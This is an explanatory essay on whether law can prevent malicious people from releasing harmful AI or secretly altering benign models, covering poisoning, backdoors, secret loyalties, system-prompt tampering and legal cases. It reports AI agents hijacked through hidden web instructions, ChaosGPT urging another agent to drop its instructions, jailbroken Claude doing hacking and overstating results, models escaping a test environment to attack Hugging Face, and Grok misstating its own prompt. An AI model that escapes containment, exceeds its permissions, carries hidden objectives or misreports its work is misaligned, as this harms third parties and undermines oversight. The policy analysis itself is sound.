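# Whether law can stop a malicious actor from releasing a harmful AI or secretly altering a benign one

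## What a malicious actor might do and what law can do about it

Much of the work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety deals with accidents, in which a system meant to be useful does damage. A malicious actor, by contrast, is a person, group or state that intends an AI system to cause harm. Law already forbids most of what such an actor would want to achieve, since hacking, fraud and killing are crimes whether or not they involve AI. It is less clear whether law can stop the actor before they commit these crimes.

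A malicious actor can build a model, or take one that somebody else published, and release it with a harmful objective. The actor can also secretly alter a system that others built to be benign. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, makes much the same distinction between people who deploy AI agents for harm and people who hijack agents that others operate. In its example of hijacking, hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code.

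Harmful release and covert alteration can overlap. Someone who retrains a model to cause harm and puts it online has released a harmful system, whether they stole the model from a company or started with an open-weight model, which its developer published for anyone to download and modify. Covert alteration differs because other people keep trusting the altered system. It also has a victim, the developer, who has records to search and a motive to find the culprit. When an actor runs a downloaded model on a private computer, nobody is in that position.

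### Four places where an objective can change

A harmful objective can enter at each stage of making and using an AI model. A developer produces the model by running training code over data, which creates a file of numbers, the model weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. An operator then builds the model into a product, and a user asks the product to do something.

The last stage is the easiest to reach. The law firm Dickinson Wright (2026) explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* that an AI agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out, logging into applications and running code along the way. A malicious user need only give it a harmful goal. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the agent will often refuse. The user may then try to get around the refusal, which is known as "jailbreaking".

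A malicious actor could alter the system prompt, which is ordinary text containing the standing instructions an operator gives a deployed model before any user writes to it. Anyone who can edit this text can change the product's behaviour for every user at once, without changing the model.

A malicious actor can make a deeper change by altering the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can train it further for a new purpose, and an intruder on the developer's servers could replace the original with an altered copy. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this replacement a model swap in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems. They worry about it more than crude damage to the weights, which developers can spot by comparing the model with saved earlier versions.

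An attacker's earliest targets are the training data and code. Data poisoning means adding material to the training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only under a condition they chose, or more generally a hidden objective, which is a goal that neither developers nor users know about.

The stage at which someone tampers with an AI affects how hard the change is to undo, as well as what access they need. An operator can restore a system prompt as soon as someone notices the change, and can reload the weights if a clean copy exists. If someone tampered with the training data, every copy of the weights may carry the fault.

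### Copying and altering

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality, which means preventing people from reading or copying a model without permission, and integrity, which means preventing them from changing it without permission.

A company can keep its model's weights secret and still fail to protect the model from tampering. If it stores the weights on machines from which no large file can leave, a thief can't take them. But a person can plant documents on the public websites where the company collects its training data without ever reaching those machines, and an employee with the right to approve updates can send out a bad version through the normal channel. The weights of an open-weight model are public, but the developer can publish a hash, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file, and users can check their downloads against it.

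A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the developer approved, not that the training was clean. Banerjee and Aarne add that weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable reference to check them against, and that poisoned data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. They think confidentiality is getting more attention, partly through a report on securing model weights by RAND, a US research organisation, but that government and industry both neglect integrity.

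### Who would do it, and what they would need

A lone individual can release a harmful AI with just an account with an agent provider or a computer that can run an open-weight model. Secretly altering an AI from outside the developer is harder. An individual can plant material in public data that a developer may collect, as one security researcher did in 2025 to weaken the safeguards of the DeepSeek R1 model, but cannot control whether the material survives filtering or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne consider terrorist organisations similarly limited, with small budgets and modest skills, but expect AI tools to narrow the gap.

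Criminal groups want money, and they can make much more from ransomware or from stealing a model's weights than from tampering with the model. Banerjee and Aarne consider a possible exception, in which criminals bias the models that investment firms consult and trade ahead of the effect, but they find the profit too uncertain to justify the effort. Their reasoning does not extend to releasing a harmful AI, because a group that already makes its living by breaking into computers has obvious uses for an agent that can do the same.

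Most data for the later stages of training comes from private sources, so tampering with it usually takes an insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses access that an employer lawfully gave. Banerjee and Aarne rate the insider threat as moderately likely and think the prospect of prosecution deters some of it. In the US, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but the law is less certain in other cases. Prosecutors would then probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, nobody has tested that act against an employee who corrupted a model they had permission to work on.

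Company leaders face even fewer obstacles. A chief executive can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that might expose it. They would probably give the model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden objective that serves a particular person or organisation. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. Those cases show that executives can deceive regulators and investors when nobody checks them, though none involved an AI model.

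States have money, undisclosed software flaws to exploit and intelligence services that can recruit insiders. Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely to attack a model's integrity, judging by motive and means rather than a count of cases. States can also use AI agents of their own. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, describes a report by the AI company Anthropic on cyber attacks in which several agents together handle reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft. The report's cases include a Russian espionage operation. States that hold back do so mostly because they fear exposure, diplomatic damage and retaliation. The threat of prison does little to deter a state, except through the individuals it employs.

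### Two early statements of the problem

AI safety researchers considered deliberate harm well before anyone deployed such agents. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangerous systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and by cause (a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment or the system's own self-modification). This gives eight pathways, with deliberate harm before deployment as path a and after deployment as path b.

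Path a covers malware with real intelligence, military robots, and software that commits crimes while shielding its creator from legal responsibility. It also covers sabotage of an unfinished project by anyone with access ("a programmer, tester, even janitor") and the deliberate supply of unsafe training data. Path b covers lying to a finished system, ordering it to do something illegal, or hacking it. In Yampolskiy's example, someone reverses the sign of the measure a system tries to maximise, and a program meant to cure cancer then tries to produce as many cases as it can. He also foresaw off-the-shelf software with a "just add goals" design, which fairly describes today's agents.

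His division by timing does not match the division between release and alteration. Path a includes both the malevolent designer and the person who sabotages someone else's project, while path b includes both the user who gives the AI criminal orders and the hacker. *The AI risk repository* (2024) later adopted the taxonomy as its starting framework. It classified a person's use of a language model to write fake news for political gain under path b.

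Yampolskiy argued that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, and he repeated the claim in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). He reasoned that a designer who wants to cause harm can include every fault that others produce by accident. He also pointed out that a common sceptical objection, that the feared side effects may never appear in real systems, does not apply when the designer wants those effects. These arguments concern the worst case and leave open how often anyone would try to build such an AI.

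He wrote that very little could prevent the deliberate creation of malevolent AI until it counts as a crime. He also thought that little would work against paths a and b once AI systems are widespread, so a criminal law looks necessary but may not be enough. Such a law would also be hard to draft, he thought, because a legislature would have to distinguish "malevolent AI" from the somewhat more effective weapons that states build deliberately.

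Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason to doubt that a criminal law would be enough. He imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Every state would outlaw the device and punish its use severely. He argues that cities would still be destroyed, because in any large population a few people would use it, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He calls those who would act to destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable group of this kind, which in a world of eight billion means over 8,000 people. The threat of punishment deters only people who mind being punished. Bostrom concludes that, for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would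 be inadequate even if every offender were certain to be caught.

Making the group smaller would not help much either. Bostrom suggests that halving it might cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be, so the number of willing people needed to cause a disaster could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Halving the group changes its size by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is only 5 to 10 per cent of the range if the uncertainty spans three to six orders.

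The argument is conditional. Bostrom's larger hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at policing and global governance. He treats this as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The economist Hanson (2018), responding to an earlier version in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the membership of the residual is not fixed. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of its members, so opposing totalitarianism would shrink the group. However, his main illustration is a character in a novel, and Bostrom's point about halving the residual limits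 what even a successful programme could gain.

The argument applies to AI only if a system is both easy to turn to harm and so destructive that even a handful of uses would be intolerable. Agents are easy to direct, but that does not show that one person with an agent could do harm on the scale of destroying a city. Bostrom also allows for an early period, perhaps several years, when a dangerous technology still requires specialists and special equipment, and screening the few people with access would noticeably reduce the risk. Such screening suits the staff of companies that train the most advanced models, but not the users of open-weight models.

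### Four things law can do

Law can punish an act afterwards, require developers to take precautions, restrict who may build or release a system, and fund or organise detection. Several proposals from late 2026 illustrate these approaches. Many respond to incidents in which a company's AI agents broke into other people's computers although nobody at the company wanted them to, so they don't fully fit the case of a malicious actor.

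US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill had not passed as of 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright. It would add little to what the existing statute forbids for someone who deliberately sets an agent to hack. The developer's duty matters more because it could make the agent harder to misuse.

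Australia is considering a similar duty. After an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, the government accepted a review's recommendations. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that these include a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says the plan also includes a safety regulator, independent checks of models and rapid notice of security incidents. The government intends to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. All these duties fall on companies, so they would not bind a person who strips the safeguards from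 a downloaded model.

Restrictions on release apply before any harm occurs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft bill that Anthropic is lobbying for. Under the draft, an independent evaluator who found that a model risked causing $1 billion in damage, or killing or injuring more than 50 people, would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who could halt the release. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence. Neither proposal is law. The process in Anthropic's draft depends on the company submitting to evaluation, and it would catch a hidden objective only if the evaluator could find it.

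Stopping covert alteration therefore depends heavily on detection, since nobody can punish or repair a change that nobody has noticed. Banerjee and Aarne propose measures that require money and organisation more than new prohibitions. They want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' defences and private specialists try to poison their models. They also propose voluntary security frameworks, a centre where developers and agencies share information about threats, and research programmes, because they doubt that market incentives alone will be enough to fund the work.

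Bostrom describes a much more extensive form of detection, in which a state watches every citizen through a wearable camera and microphone. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of global output. He grants that such a system could entrench a despotic regime and does not say whether the protection would be worth it.

### From present systems to AGI

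The evidence on these questions comes from existing systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and people dispute whether any current system qualifies. If developers build AGI with the same methods, the four places where an objective can change will remain, but a single successful attack could do much more harm and leave less time to correct it.

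The more harm an attack can do, the more reliably a law must prevent it. A statute that stops nine attempts in ten is good when each successful attempt only loses a company some data. Bostrom illustrates this with a five-person team that works for a year. If the team could make one small nuclear device, most cities would survive, but if it could make a sufficiently deadly pathogen, that one team could kill billions with a single release.

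Time already matters with far weaker systems. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented case, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a coding agent that much of American industry uses. The developer discovers this nine months later, when every system updated in the meantime is suspect. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but may gain both soon. The attacker's methods might stay the same, because in their account a secret loyalty differs from a simple backdoor mainly in the model's capabilities.

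Ordinary deterrence would also fail against a system that escaped everyone's control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal liability and even force may lose their effect on a capable AI that does not weigh costs as people or states do. A court could still imprison whoever released the system, but that would not stop it. In Bostrom's worst case, a disaster comes with hours or days of warning, so any legal power to intervene would have to exist beforehand.

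## Punishment after the fact: two computer worms, ChaosGPT and a state hacking campaign

Long before anyone built an AI agent, people released programs they could not call back. Two early examples are computer worms, which copy themselves from one machine to the next. The first spread in 1988 in a country that had a law covering the act, but the second came in 2000 from a country that had no such law. Two later cases involve AI: an agent whose user told it to destroy humanity, and a hacking campaign in which an AI model did most of the hacking.

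### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University when he wrote his worm. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, describes his aim as demonstrating how weak the security of computer networks was. He wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, so he had it check whether a machine already held a copy before installing another. He expected other programmers to fake the answer to that check, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

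That ratio was far too high. The worm returned to the same machines much more often than Morris had expected, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

Morris had released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out anonymous instructions for killing it. The worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late. By most accounts, a friend then exposed him by accidentally revealing his initials to a newspaper reporter.

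A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress had passed two years before the worm. Instead of going to prison, he got three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine, and had to pay the costs of his supervision.

Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. At the time, the act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or locks out other users, causing a loss of at least $1,000. The court held that someone who intended the access could be convicted even if they did not intend the damage, mainly because Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access only.

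Morris also argued that he had accounts on some of the networked computers and had only exceeded the access they gave him. The court replied that he had used a mail program and a user directory for purposes they were not designed for, and that the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

### ILOVEYOU, 2000

On 4 May 2000, people around the world began receiving an email with an attachment that looked like a love letter. Opening the attachment overwrote files, stole passwords and sent the same email to everyone in the victim's address book. The worm reportedly infected 45 million machines within a day (BBC News, *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*), and the British Parliament shut down its email for several hours. Damage estimates run from $5.5 billion (the low end of the range in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meeting the Author of the #LoveBug*) to $10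 billion (CBS News, *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*).

Within a few days, internet providers traced the worm to a telephone line in a Manila apartment where Onel de Guzman, a computer student, lived. His professors also noticed that the worm resembled a thesis proposal of his that they had rejected, for a program that steals internet passwords.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the National Bureau of Investigation had been watching the apartment since the Saturday but could not act immediately because hacking was not a crime in the Philippines. When agents raided the apartment on 8 May, they found 17 diskettes and some accessories, but no computer. De Guzman told the BBC many years later that his mother had hidden his equipment.

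Investigators then looked for a law to charge him under and chose a 1998 one against the fraudulent use of "access devices" such as credit cards and passwords, which carried a penalty of up to 20 years. As reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*, a senior justice official decided that this law did not cover computer crime. The bureau still filed charges under it and added a theft charge. Prosecutors dismissed them all in August, repeating that the access device law did not apply and finding too little evidence of theft. The bureau asked them to reconsider, according to The Irish Times' *New attempt to jail love bug man*, but no prosecution followed.

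The Philippines had a suitable law by then, but lawmakers had passed it a month after the worm appeared, too late to apply to de Guzman. The bill had been before Congress for four years. Cutler (2000), in the radio report *Philippines / Cyber Law*, attributed the delay partly to legislators who did not understand the bill. De Guzman had meanwhile received several job offers, at least one from Silicon Valley.

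Legal experts told Cutler that countries without such laws could become havens for computer criminals. Hacking is now a crime in the Philippines, so someone like de Guzman who used an AI agent to steal passwords there today would face charges. Someone who publishes a harmful model and leaves others to use it is harder to prosecute. If publishing the model is not an offence where that person lives, prosecutors may have to search for a fitting charge, as the Manila investigators did.

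### ChaosGPT, 2023

In April 2023, about a month after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, someone used Auto-GPT, an open-source project, to set up an agent named ChaosGPT. Auto-GPT turned a chat model into an agent that could plan, search the web and use other models. The user told ChaosGPT to "destroy humanity," "establish global dominance," and "attain immortality," and set it to run until it had achieved these goals.

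Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device. It enlisted a second AI agent to help with the research. When that agent replied that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT tried to persuade it to ignore its instructions, failed, and went back to searching. At the time of the article, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

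Vice does not name the user, who had published a video of the experiment, and mentions no legal action. A prosecutor would probably have struggled to find a charge, because looking up a bomb and posting an ominous tweet are lawful in most places, and the user may have been joking.

Several AI safety works nevertheless treat the episode as a warning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites it as evidence that people could deliberately build AIs with dangerous goals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) grants that ChaosGPT was "impotent" but argues that one person with a capable, unsafeguarded agent would be enough to cause a loss of control. ChaosGPT is poor evidence of what agents can do, especially since they have improved enormously. It is better evidence of how people might use them, because someone told an agent to destroy humanity within weeks of the tools becoming available,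 whether or not they meant it.

### GTG-1002, 2025

The attackers in the fourth case certainly meant harm. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them.

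The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data by intelligence value. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators posed as staff of legitimate security firms testing defences. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

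Anthropic found the group by monitoring how customers used its product. Over ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its report mentions no arrests or charges and gives no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. The bans stopped this group from using those accounts but did not stop other groups, since Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers more than 30 others.

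### What makes a threat deter

Economists have a simple account of why some of these people might have been deterred and others not. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats the offender as someone who weighs costs and benefits like anybody else. In the simplest version, a person commits a crime if the gain is larger than the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity:

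g > p × f

Here g is the gain and f the penalty, measured in the same units, and p is the probability of punishment. A one-in-two chance of two years in prison and a one-in-twenty chance of twenty years both give an expected penalty of one year. Under this formula, a government could save money by catching fewer criminals and punishing them more harshly.

That only works if the expected penalty is all people care about. A small chance of a long sentence is a bigger gamble than a large chance of a short one, so someone who enjoys risk will prefer it even when the expected penalty is the same. Raising p therefore deters such people more than raising f by the same proportion. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed decades of research on deterrence, also finds that the likelihood of arrest deters more than the length of the sentence.

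De Guzman's case is the extreme one. The access device law carried up to 20 years in prison but did not apply to him, so his expected sentence under it was zero. The operators behind GTG-1002 probably also face a close to zero chance of punishment, as long as they stay in a country whose government sponsors their work. A longer sentence in an American statute would change little for them.

The formula also hides a difficulty, because offenders weigh the penalty they expect, and Morris and De Guzman both misjudged what they were releasing. Morris thought his worm would go almost unnoticed. De Guzman told the BBC that he only wanted passwords so that he could get online without paying, and that he was surprised when the worm reached Europe and the US. A penalty that rises with the damage does little to deter someone who expects to cause hardly any. Neither man was therefore a malicious actor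 in the full sense, so the worms are better evidence of how the law handles a release than of how it handles malice.

### When suing is not enough

A victim can also sue for damages, and the prospect of paying them may persuade people to take care. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asks when liability works better than safety rules that apply before any harm. He lists four considerations: whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, whether the person who caused the harm could pay for all of it, whether that person might never be sued, and the administrative costs of each approach.

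A person who owns $50,000 has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs others $50,000 or $50 million, since they lose everything either way. They will also take too little care if they expect not to be sued. Where these problems are serious, the case for setting rules in advance is stronger. The working-paper version, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), concludes that activities that seriously endanger health or the environment should be directly constrained in important ways. Regulators also make mistakes, because they often lack information. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), a companion paper by Shavell, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

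Both worms caused more damage than their creators could pay for. Morris's fine was less than the cost of cleaning up the worst-hit site alone. De Guzman, who could not afford a dial-up connection, could not have paid for several billion dollars of damage. GTG-1002 differs because, if Anthropic is right, its sponsor is a state with ample money, but the victims have no easy way to make that state pay.

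The chance of avoiding a lawsuit varies more. Morris tried to hide and failed. De Guzman escaped even though investigators found him within days, which suggests that identifying the culprit is only part of the problem. ChaosGPT did no damage that anyone could sue over, but if it had, its author's anonymity would have mattered.

Shavell was writing about accidents, and people who want to do harm may not be deterred by the prospect of paying for it. His point about inability to pay still applies. Prison partly solves this problem, since people without money can still be locked up, but prison sentences also have an upper limit. A person who already faces life in prison for killing ten people faces no worse punishment for killing a million. If someone could cause that much harm with an AGI, the fine and the sentence would both reach their limits at a far lower level of harm.

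### Fewer willing people or fewer able people

A calculation with invented numbers compares the threat of punishment with limits on access. Suppose that 10,000 people are able to commit some harmful act, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in any year. The expected number of attempts is then 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one attempt within ten years is 1 − e^(−1), about 63 per cent.

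| Invented scenario | People able to act | Expected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrence | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Punishment deters 90% of those who would try | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Access limited, no deterrence | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Access limited and 90% deterred | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Wide access, 90% deterred | 10 million | 100 | almost 100% |

A criminal law that deterred nine in ten of those who would otherwise try would be a remarkable success, but it would still leave a 10 per cent chance of at least one attempt. Punishment would have to deter 99 in 100 to do as well as limiting access to 100 people. That may be impossible if some people do not mind punishment, as Bostrom argues of his "apocalyptic residual". If they make up a fifth of those who would try, a law that deterred everyone else would still leave 0.2 expected attempts and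 an 18 per cent chance of at least one.

The wide-access scenario matters for open-weight models. Once millions of people can do something, people will regularly attempt it even if the threat of punishment is very effective.

The calculation assumes that the 100 people who keep their access are as dangerous as the others. They may be safer if an employer has screened them, or riskier if a foreign intelligence service is more likely to try to recruit them. The calculation also counts attempts rather than successes. ChaosGPT was an attempt of sorts, and if only one attempt in 100 worked, the 63 per cent in the top row would become a 1 per cent chance of actual harm. The calculation also leaves out the drawbacks of limiting access, which fall mostly on people who would have used the technology well.

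The low success rate is less reassuring when systems are more capable. Shutting down an infected computer removed Morris's worm from it, and computers were typically shut down every week or two. A highly capable agent told to survive and spread might be harder to remove, in which case the chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters most.

### Hacking that nobody ordered

Someone who orders an AI agent to break into a computer intends the break-in, and hacking law can treat the agent as a tool. Applying the law is harder when no person gave the order. In July 2026, two OpenAI models left the company's confined test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not anticipated this.

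Offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depend on a person's state of mind. In the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, one offence requires that a person access a US government computer "intentionally", and another that they act "knowingly and with intent to defraud". Even under the broad reading used to convict Morris, someone must have meant to get into a computer without permission, and no such person is known in the Hugging Face case.

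*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, includes comments from several legal scholars. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston had written that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law currently treats an AI agent very differently. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah doubted that courts are ready to find intent in anything nonhuman. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thought a criminal case against the company was unlikely to succeed because the company or an individual would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Criminal law usually defines recklessness less strictly, as consciously ignoring a serious risk, and a prosecutor might rely on that definition instead.

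The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make such a case against a developer easier. Les Leopold, in an opinion piece for Common Dreams, goes further and calls for prosecuting executives under existing law. He thinks one serious prosecution could change the industry's behaviour almost overnight. That is possible, but the prosecution would have to overcome Calo's objection.

The experts AFP consulted thought a civil suit more promising, because the burden of proof is lower. Tokson described two approaches. Under strict liability, the company pays if its agent breaks out and causes damage, however careful it was. Under negligence, the court considers whether the company took reasonable care and whether anyone could have foreseen what happened. Calo pointed out that foreseeability will be easier to prove in future cases, because defendants can no longer say that nothing like this has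 happened before. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, wanted companies to be accountable for such attacks but said his company would not take legal action at that time.

In civil suits, California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. As Leopold explains, this does not make defendants automatically liable. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. AB 316 does not apply to criminal cases, where the prosecution still has to prove a human state of mind.

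### Sabotage that looks like a malfunction

The requirement to prove a guilty mind protects people whose AI really malfunctioned. It might also protect a saboteur who plants a harmful objective in a model and lets everyone believe the training went wrong. The scholars who commented on Hugging Face do not discuss this possibility, and the argument that follows is an inference from the cases.

Real malfunctions are now common enough that sabotage could be mistaken for one. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, and that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of affected third parties. Many of these agents overstepped because they hit an obstacle during an ordinary task. If a saboteur had trained one of them to overstep in a way that served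 the saboteur's aims, an investigator would at first have little reason to treat it differently.

De Guzman tried a simple version of this excuse at a press conference a week after the worm appeared. Asked whether he might have released it by accident, he replied, "It is possible." No court ever had to decide whether to believe him. In 2001, Jan de Wit, a young Dutchman, released a worm disguised as a photograph of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. He denied that he had meant to cause damage, but the court rejected the denial and sentenced him to 150 hours of community service. Judges regularly infer intent from what a person did, and building a program that mails itself to strangers is good evidence of what its author intended.

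The intent behind a planted objective could be harder to prove, because the saboteur does not need to write any instruction that states the goal, and poisoned training data may look like carelessness. How much a claim of carelessness helps depends on whether the saboteur had permission to access the data. An outsider who broke into the developer's systems has already committed the crime of unauthorised access, and under the Morris reading the prosecution would not have needed to prove that they intended the damage. An employee whose job includes editing the training data has permission, so the case against them may rest almost entirely on showing that a particular change was deliberate.

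Good records would help prosecutors here, particularly if two people had to approve each change. Loris Degioanni, head of technology at the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that oversight of an agent must rely on reliable sources that nobody can modify rather than on the agent's own account. The same reasoning applies to the people who train the agent, because a log that a saboteur can edit is weak evidence.

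As a side effect, AB 316 could give companies a reason to look for a saboteur instead of accepting that a model simply went wrong. A company sued over a sabotaged model cannot blame the model's autonomy, but it can argue that a third party caused the harm or shares the fault. The saboteur cannot blame the model's autonomy either, because they also "modified" the AI, but a victim would have to discover that there was a saboteur before suing them.

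### What criminal law allows before the harm

Criminal law does more than deter people with penalties. Once an act is a crime, the police can investigate it, obtain search warrants and seize equipment. They can also arrest someone who has started but not finished, because criminal law generally punishes attempts, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act expressly covers attempts and conspiracies to commit its offences. These powers don't depend on the offender fearing prison, so the police can use them even against Bostrom's undeterrable group.

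The lack of such a law hampered the Manila investigation. The police watched the apartment for about two days before they searched it, and by then de Guzman's computer was gone. A quicker raid might have found it, but would not have protected the victims, because the worm had already spread around the world by the time anyone was looking for its source.

The main limit on early intervention is that the police must learn of the plan in time and have evidence that it is serious. ChaosGPT's user announced everything in a public video, but a charge of attempt would probably have failed because the prosecution would have had to prove real intent and a real step towards a crime. Someone who seriously intended harm would be less likely to publish such a video.

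Anthropic had time to interrupt the GTG-1002 campaign because the attackers ran it on Anthropic's service over many days, and the company was monitoring that service. It could close the accounts without going to court. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no such record with a provider, so the police would have to learn of it from an informant, an intercepted message or the first victim.

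## Changing a deployed system's instructions: Grok and Amazon Q in 2025

In 2025, people changed the instructions of two widely used AI products without retraining the models behind them. In May, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In July, an outsider inserted destructive instructions into a released version of Amazon's coding assistant, Q. Each company undid the change within days of learning of it, and nobody is publicly known to have been charged over either.

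### Grok, May 2025

Grok replies to users of the social network X who tag it in a post. According to Newsday (2025), the change took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then began answering posts about baseball, video games, the renaming of the streaming service HBO and other subjects with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of a campaign of racial killing. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, showed it a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it replied with comments about attacks on farms.

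Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users complained that the answers were off topic, Grok apologised and immediately returned to the subject of South Africa. In several replies it claimed that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real. But according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, when CNBC asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to promote the idea, it denied this. Investigators evidently cannot rely on a chatbot's account of its own instructions.

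The off-topic replies had mostly stopped by Thursday. Late that day, xAI blamed them on an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that whoever made the change had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also promised a 24-hour team to handle bad answers that its automated systems missed. The company did not identify the employee, as WSVN noted, and did not say what had happened to them.

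A similar incident had occurred three months earlier, in February, when users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee who he said had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). He also said that the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. If both of xAI's explanations are true, the company learned in February that one person could change Grok's answers to all users, and had still not prevented this by May.

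### Whether xAI kept its promises

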